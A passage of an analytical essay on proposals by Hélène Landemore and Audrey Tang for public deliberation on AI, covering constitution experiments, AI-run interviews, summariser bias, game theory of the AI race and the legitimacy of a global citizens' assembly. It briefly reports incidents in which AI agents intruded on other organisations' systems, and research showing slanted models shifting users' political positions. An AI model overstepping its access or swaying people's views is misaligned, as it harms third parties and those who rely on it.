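About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The model with the public's version showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and the two did about equally well in language and mathematics. Raters slightly preferred the model with Anthropic's version on harmlessness. The public's model was less likely to give political opinions that matched the public's, apparently because it more often declined to give any.

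Landemore takes the result as evidence that public input "can make a model better". It supports the claim that public input can help, but Anthropic's staff could have written the same sentences about impartiality and disability themselves. The participants never discussed the principles with one another, and nobody asked them what the model should do when two principles conflict, which is where most of the hard choices are. The resulting model was experimental. Landemore complains that in January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution written by a small internal team, with input from the model and a few outside experts.

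Her second example from Anthropic is much larger. *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes a week in December 2025 when the company invited everyone with a Claude account to talk to an AI interviewer. The interviewer asked people set questions, such as what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and adapted its follow-ups to their answers. The 80,508 participants were in 159 countries and used 70 languages. About 23,000 were in North America and 2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa, whose population is about three times as large.

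Claude also sorted the answers, putting each person's main hope into one of nine categories. The largest, at 19 percent, was doing better work. The interviews show that a company can question people all over the world within a week. But they were mostly about users' own hopes and fears, and nobody had to agree on a rule. Anthropic reports that the answers inform how it builds Claude and helped shape its next study, on users' wellbeing, but it doesn't name a rule it changed because of them.

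The figures for OpenAI and Meta come from Landemore. OpenAI's 2023 Democratic Inputs programme, which she advised, chose 10 teams from nearly 1,000 applicants to build prototypes for collecting public input. She thinks it fell far short of what the company's reach could support, and she mentions no decision that it changed. Meta's 2022 forum on bullying in virtual reality had nearly 6,500 participants in 32 countries. Two later forums, in 2023 and 2024, each asked more than 1,000 people about generative AI, including how open chatbots should be with users and what data they should keep.

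Of these trials, only the Meta forums clearly involved deliberation on a large scale. When Landemore spoke to Democracy Technologies, she had not been able to find out their outcomes. She now tells Mark Zuckerberg that he "proved that public deliberation can work at a large scale". Perhaps he did, if "work" means that people talked productively, but that doesn't show whether Meta did what they recommended.

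### Who summarises the answers

No one can read a hundred million conversations, so an AI system would have to condense them, and AI systems' answers favor some values over others. In June 2026 The Economist put questions from the World Values Survey, which has polled people in more than 100 countries since 1981, to 25 frontier models. According to Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026), which quotes the article at length, most of the models gave answers that were more secular and more supportive of personal freedom than those of even most Western publics. Landemore says the models also compress the world's moral diversity.

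This is only indirect evidence about summaries, since a secular model can perhaps give a fair account of a sermon, as a secular person can. Weinberg (2026) addresses summaries directly in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*. He warns that summarising tools tend to lose rare views, smooth over disagreements and adopt the framing of whoever speaks the majority language. In one of his hypothetical cases, 200 of 10,000 comments on a transit plan concern a single immigrant neighbourhood, and the summary reduces them to "community impact". A worldwide consultation would include thousands of such neighbourhoods, whose concerns could be lost in the same way.

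Bias can also enter earlier, while people are giving their answers. The Economist cites an experiment by Jillian Fisher and others in which Democrats who talked to a model with a Republican slant became more likely to take Republican positions, and the reverse happened with Republicans. It also cites work by Hannah Waight and co-authors, who found that models give more pro-regime answers in the languages of countries with less media freedom. An AI interviewer with these tendencies could nudge people in different directions depending on the language they speak. The results would then show regional differences that the interviewer had partly created.

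Landemore's main safeguard is to have several companies' models work on the draft together, so that there is a record of where they disagree. This would help against the quirks of a single model but would do less about a bias the models share, just as a majority of voters who make the same mistake is no wiser than one of them. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models with thousands of people from both countries, and found that American values persist in the Chinese models. Tunguz (2026) notes that in The Economist's test Google's Gemini was close to the Chinese model Qwen, while two DeepSeek models were far apart. Picking models from different countries is therefore not enough, and organisers would do better to choose models whose measured values differ.

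She also suggests interpretability tools, which are used to look inside a model for the causes of its output. She is right not to rely on them heavily, since few members of the public could judge the findings. Her best safeguard is having people check the draft in the later stages, but those checks are also the safeguard most likely to happen too late.

Some simpler checks could start at once. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* argues that people should be able to trace a summary back to what they said and contest it. Weinberg would show participants how the system had categorised their input and let them flag mistakes. Huang and colleagues published their anonymised data and the code they used, so outsiders could build a different constitution from the same votes. Private conversations are harder to anonymise than votes, but a group independent of the companies could read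 a random sample of a few thousand and write its own summary for comparison. These checks wouldn't delay the draft much, but Landemore doesn't ask for them in her essay.

### Depending on the companies

Under the plan, AI companies would collect and condense the public's answers about who should govern AI, even though Landemore had called trusting these companies "kind of a joke". Their models may not be neutral about the candidates either, since the Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* reports clear differences in which people, companies and countries they favour. A month after the plan, Landemore (2026) argued with Tang in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that safety evaluators who are hired by the labs and use the labs' own risk thresholds cannot reassure a rival. It is hard to see why a consultation run by the labs would do better. In Anthropic's survey, only 15 percent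 of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. According to a note on the August essay, Landemore herself used Claude to brainstorm how the stages would fit together and to test some of her claims, which is not improper but shows how hard it is to stay independent of these systems.

She wants the UN to convene the final assembly so that the companies don't end up owning the process they start. But that assembly would meet years after the companies had chosen the wording of the questions. Public bodies could be involved much sooner. California already runs an AI-assisted platform, Engaged California, which is asking residents about AI's effects on work and society. Gardels, in *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late*, compares it to her live online stage. Engaged California doesn't have a billion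 users, and Weinberg warns that most public institutions lack the staff to check the tools they buy, but voters can remove the people in charge.

None of the three companies appears to have answered her publicly. Gardels, who edits the magazine that published her plan, is encouraged by Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's new head of global affairs, who was a key figure in designing Engaged California and has said that "democracies must set the terms on which this technology advances". But someone who wanted to leave the matter entirely to Congress could say the same. When Anthropic published its survey in June, it wrote that companies building AI should not be the only ones to set its direction. It added that the more clearly surveys measure the public's hopes and concerns, the better companies can meet them. Under that arrangement, companies consult the public but still make the decisions.

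## A citizens' assembly to set the pace of AI, and its claim to authority

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei called for AI models to improve more slowly, and promised outside evaluators employee-level access to Anthropic's systems. Within hours Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI, and Elon Musk replied "Dario is right." More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had already asked the US government to back an international slowdown. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) links the executives' calls to several incidents in which AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' systems.

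Eleven days later Landemore and Tang published an essay on why agreement among executives would not stop the race. Each company fears that a rival will overtake it. The American and Chinese governments fear the same of each other, and "If we slow down, China wins" is the main argument that American labs and officials use against binding regulation. So the race between countries is the companies' best excuse for racing each other. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of the labs and national governments.

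### The race as a stag hunt

The essay borrows a parable from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A party of hunters can bring down a stag only if all of them hold their positions. If one leaves to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, the stag escapes. All of them prefer the stag, so a hunter leaves only after losing faith in the others. Landemore and Tang think AI is like this, because every lab and government would do best if all of them slowed down together, but none wants to slow down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so even complete trust wouldn't help.

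The following numbers, which do not come from the essay, illustrate how much depends on this difference. The first number in each cell is your payoff and the second is your rival's.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You slow down | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| You race | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If your rival slows down with probability p, slowing down gives you 4p on average, and racing gives you 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Slowing down is better only if 4p > 2 + p, so p has to be above two thirds, which is a lot of trust to place in a rival. A government that thinks the other side is 60 percent likely to keep its word should still race, even though both sides would prefer that neither raced.

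Now suppose racing alone pays 5 instead of 3. Racing then gives you 2 + 3p, which beats 4p for every possible p, so you would race even if you were certain your rival would slow down. Your rival would do the same, and you would both end up with 2. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and assurances about your rival's intentions can't change the outcome.

Landemore and Tang think AI fits the first case, because racing wins only "a temporary lead that might ruin everyone, the leader included". Their view is most plausible if the main danger is losing control of an AI system, since an uncontrolled system would be no safer for the country that built it. But AI that speeds up AI research could turn a lead of a few months into a lasting one, and a country with much better hacking tools might be able to disable its rival's defences. The payoff from racing alone would then look closer to 5.

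The players also have to believe that they are in a stag hunt. The Trump administration rejected the calls for a slowdown, and Hendrix quotes the president telling reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins". Someone who believes that probably thinks racing alone yields 5. One such government is enough to prevent cooperation, because its rival will expect it to race and should then race too. The companies' problem is easier, at least in principle, since a national law could slow down all of a country's labs without requiring them to trust each other.

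### What a witness could add

The essay's remedy is assurance, which requires verification and a witness that all sides find credible. Verification may help even in the harder case, the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose racing alone yields 5 if nobody notices, but inspectors have a probability q of catching a cheat early enough for the rival to start racing too, which leaves both with 2. Racing against a rival who slows down then yields 5(1 − q) + 2q, or 5 − 3q. Once q is above one third, this is less than the 4 each side gets if both slow down, and the game becomes a stag hunt. If q is two thirds, you need to be only 40 percent confident that your rival will slow down to do the same.

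But this works partly through a threat, which fits poorly with Landemore and Tang's claim that the way out of a stag hunt "is not coercion". It also fails if the cheat is too far ahead by the time anyone notices.

It is less obvious why the witness should be a group of ordinary citizens. An assembly could hire the evaluators itself, so that they no longer worked for the labs they were checking. But its members couldn't inspect a data centre and would only be passing on what the inspectors told them. A suspicious government might prefer to send its own inspectors, as the United States and the Soviet Union did, without a neutral witness, under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. AI training runs are harder to count than missiles, but that is a reason to want better inspectors rather than a citizens' assembly.

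An assembly seems better suited to choosing the pace that inspectors would check. Whichever side is ahead will want a limit that preserves its lead, while the other will want time to catch up. Both might find it easier to accept a proposal that came from neither of them. But the Chinese and US governments might not see the assembly as neutral. If its seats matched the world's population, 100 members would include about 17 people from China and 4 from the United States. The US government could object to those numbers and also doubt that the Chinese members were free to disagree with their government.

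### Who authorised the members?

In the five national polls that Hendrix collected, between 55 and 77 percent of American adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites 63 percent support for a pause in AI development and data centre construction to allow time for safeguards. But people can want a slowdown without wanting 100 or 1,000 strangers to decide how long it lasts, and the respondents were all American.

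The president of France's National Assembly told the members of the end-of-life convention that they had no legitimacy to decide. As Landemore recalled the exchange to Chwalisz, the president granted that they represented the country's diversity but objected that this did not make them representatives. The distinction is fair, since even a lawyer who shares your age, sex and income doesn't represent you until you hire her.

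Landemore answers that a lottery gives everyone an equal chance of a seat. That makes the selection fair, but fair selection doesn't by itself give the people selected authority over everyone else. Nwanevu compares those who aren't picked to holders of losing lottery tickets, who own "just a piece of paper". He also cites a 2024 paper in which Landemore suggests that assemblies might be legitimate as a form of mass deliberation once 10 to 15 percent of the population had served in them. Ten percent of the world's roughly 5.8 billion adults would fill 580,000 assemblies of 1,000 people, so a single global assembly would fall far short of that threshold.

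Traditional public meetings give only a little support to a global assembly's claim to authority. In their 2023 proposal, Landemore and colleagues pointed to Swiss Landsgemeinden, Indian gram sabhas and East African barazas. These are good evidence that people in very different societies want a direct say, but any local voter can normally attend such a meeting, whereas almost nobody could join a global assembly.

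A mandate from outside the assembly would give it a stronger claim to authority. Michigan's voters, for example, voted to create their redistricting commission, though they didn't choose its 13 members. Nobody can hold such a vote worldwide, so Landemore turns to the United Nations, which she wants to convene the final assembly in her three-stage plan. A General Assembly resolution would be a form of authorisation. But the UN's members are national governments, many of them undemocratic, and the September essay proposes an assembly independent of national governments. If governments can authorise the assembly through the UN, they can also narrow its questions or refuse to renew it.

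### Removal and deference

Voters can throw out a government that slows AI too much or too little, but they can't throw out an assembly. Its members serve only briefly, which limits the damage they can do but doesn't hold anyone accountable for it. Austin argues that any system for governing AI must at a minimum be representative, transparent and accountable, and an assembly chosen by lottery is weakest on accountability. The companies do worse. As Austin points out, nobody elected Altman to decide which risks the world should accept. The comparison with companies is probably the best argument for an assembly, though an elected legislature would also do better than they do.

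Referendums would let people outside an assembly make the final decision on its proposals, even if they could not remove its members. The most important referendums on the pace of AI would be in the United States and China, but neither country has ever held a national referendum.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont raised a deeper problem in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). Suppose that when an assembly first meets, 40 percent of its members favour a strict limit on AI, the same share as in the public. After months of evidence and argument, 70 percent of the members favour it. The deliberation has worked, but the assembly no longer mirrors the public, where support is still 40 percent. People outside would have to defer blindly to a majority they don't agree with and whose reasoning they haven't followed. Lafont and the political theorist Nadia Urbinati developed this into a case against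 government by lottery in *The Lottocratic Mentality* (2024). Lafont would still use assemblies to inform and challenge public debate.

Landemore can answer with evidence that outsiders often come to agree with an assembly. She told Chwalisz that Irish voters' preferences tracked those of their assemblies "fairly closely", and she can cite the French polls on climate. But she also said that sharing tax revenue between Connecticut's towns depends on solidarity that members build in the room, and that "you can't make it appear out of thin air outside". This is very close to Lafont's point. If neighbouring towns in Connecticut have this difficulty, Americans and Chinese people who never meet will have it too.

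### A small sample of humanity

The 2021 Global Assembly on climate had 100 members, so at least 93 of the UN's 193 member states had nobody in it. In a simple random draw of that size, a country with 1 percent of the world's people, such as Germany, would have no member about 37 percent of the time (0.99^100). Organisers can prevent this by reserving seats, but only for traits they have thought of.

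An assembly's majority can also differ from humanity's by chance. If 55 percent of humanity would support a limit after hearing the evidence, a random group of 100 would have a majority against it about 13 percent of the time. With 1,000 members the risk falls below 0.1 percent, so paying for a larger assembly can mostly solve this problem.

Nwanevu's version of the objection is harder to answer. Two assemblies could match the public equally well by race, sex and class and still reach different conclusions, because one happened to include a more eloquent speaker or more people who knew the subject. It would then be unclear which of them represented the public. Governments could test how serious this problem is by putting the same question to several assemblies separately and publishing all the results. If five out of five chose a similar limit, it would be hard for governments to dismiss,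 but if they split, nobody should treat any one result as the verdict of humanity.

### Publics that last

*The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* asks why the debate has settled on deliberation and lotteries. Its author, who developed the argument with Hahrie Han, accepts that many people sincerely believe in them, but prefers a view of politics based on "contentious publics", groups that form around a shared problem and stay together to fight over it. People accept losing partly because they can organise and try again, but an assembly that has disbanded gives the losers no chance to do so.

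One example is the ten-year argument over the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys in the United States. In *Voices in the Code* (2022), David Robinson describes how doctors, patients and donor families took part. Not everyone was happy with the result, but most of those involved could accept it.

Ten years is far too long for a decision about the pace of AI. But the 1,300 employees who asked for a slowdown could refuse to work on the next model, and an assembly's recommendation would give them and other campaigners a specific limit to demand.

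### Legitimacy that comes later

Landemore also argues that a process can start with limited legitimacy and gain more over time. She made this point about her chatbot consultation, whose participants may not be representative, but it would apply to an assembly too. Men wrote most early democratic constitutions for other men, and later generations corrected the exclusion of women without voiding the constitutions.

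The history supports her in part, since people do come to accept institutions that began unfairly. But it shows only that the descendants of the women of 1788 had better reason to accept the American constitution, not that those women had good reason themselves. The constitution didn't guarantee women the vote until 1920, and they won it by organising for decades, which fits Han's view of politics. A limit on AI, by contrast, has to work within a few years, and most of the people it applies to will have had no part in choosing it.

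Her other precedent is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948. No court can enforce the declaration, but governments and campaigners cite it, and violating it can damage a state's reputation. Landemore expects a global AI constitution to have the same kind of force, though she admits that many countries violate the declaration every day.

That is a reasonable hope for a statement of what AI is for, but much less so for a slowdown. The declaration can still protect people elsewhere if one government tortures prisoners, whereas a slowdown, like the stag hunt, fails for everyone if one participant leaves. The declaration also took decades to gain its influence, and 48 governments had voted for it at the start.

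### Authority without enforcement

Even if a global assembly could answer every objection about its legitimacy, it would still lack the power to make people obey. Tang's own example from Taiwan shows why it would need that power. Scammers were using AI to impersonate Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, in online advertisements. The organisers texted 200,000 random numbers and selected 447 of the thousands who volunteered, so that the group mirrored the population. The members met in 44 virtual rooms, and an AI tool combined their proposals the same day. They wanted to label unsigned advertisements as probable scams, make platforms liable for losses from unsolicited deepfakes, and slow down the services of companies that didn't comply.

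Eighty-five percent of the members agreed, and a law passed with support from several parties. Tang reports that such advertisements on Taiwanese social media had fallen by 94 percent by 2025. The assembly could work quickly and still have an effect because a legislature was ready to act on its proposals and the state could punish platforms that ignored the law. No legislature could act on a global assembly's proposals in the same way.

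Landemore suggests other penalties for countries that defect from her AI constitution or refuse to join it, such as losing access to joint safety research or preferential chip supplies. In the example where racing alone pays 5, any penalty worth more than 1 would turn the game back into a stag hunt. But governments and chip companies would have to impose the penalty. A threat to cut off chips would worry European countries, which depend on foreign suppliers, far more than the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced ones.

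The legitimacy objections matter more if the assembly's decisions are binding. If it only gives advice, nobody has to defer to it or needs to remove its members, so it would mainly have to show that its sample was sound and that nobody had rigged its agenda. If it set a binding pace for AI, the objections about removal and blind deference would stand, because Landemore's best answer to them is a referendum and there is no way to hold one worldwide. On the *Scaling Laws* podcast in October, Landemore (2026) argued that elected officials, experts and companies should not decide AI's purpose and limits alone. That leaves room for an assembly that shares power with them, which is easier to defend than one that overrules them.

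### The UN and the Citizens' Track

The Trump administration has rejected a slowdown, so it is unlikely to sponsor an assembly on the pace of AI. The UN is a more likely sponsor. It has begun holding a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and Landemore wants the UN and national governments to commit to acting on the results of her process. Without that commitment, a global assembly on AI could end with only a statement, as the 2021 global assembly on climate did.

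The Citizens' Track on AI is the campaign closest to asking for a global assembly on AI. It aims to put local assemblies and global citizen deliberation at the centre of international AI governance. About 30 organisations support it, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly. In July it published recommendations on how the next Global Dialogue could support a citizens' track. In September it was holding workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington to design a toolkit for communities that want to run their own assemblies.
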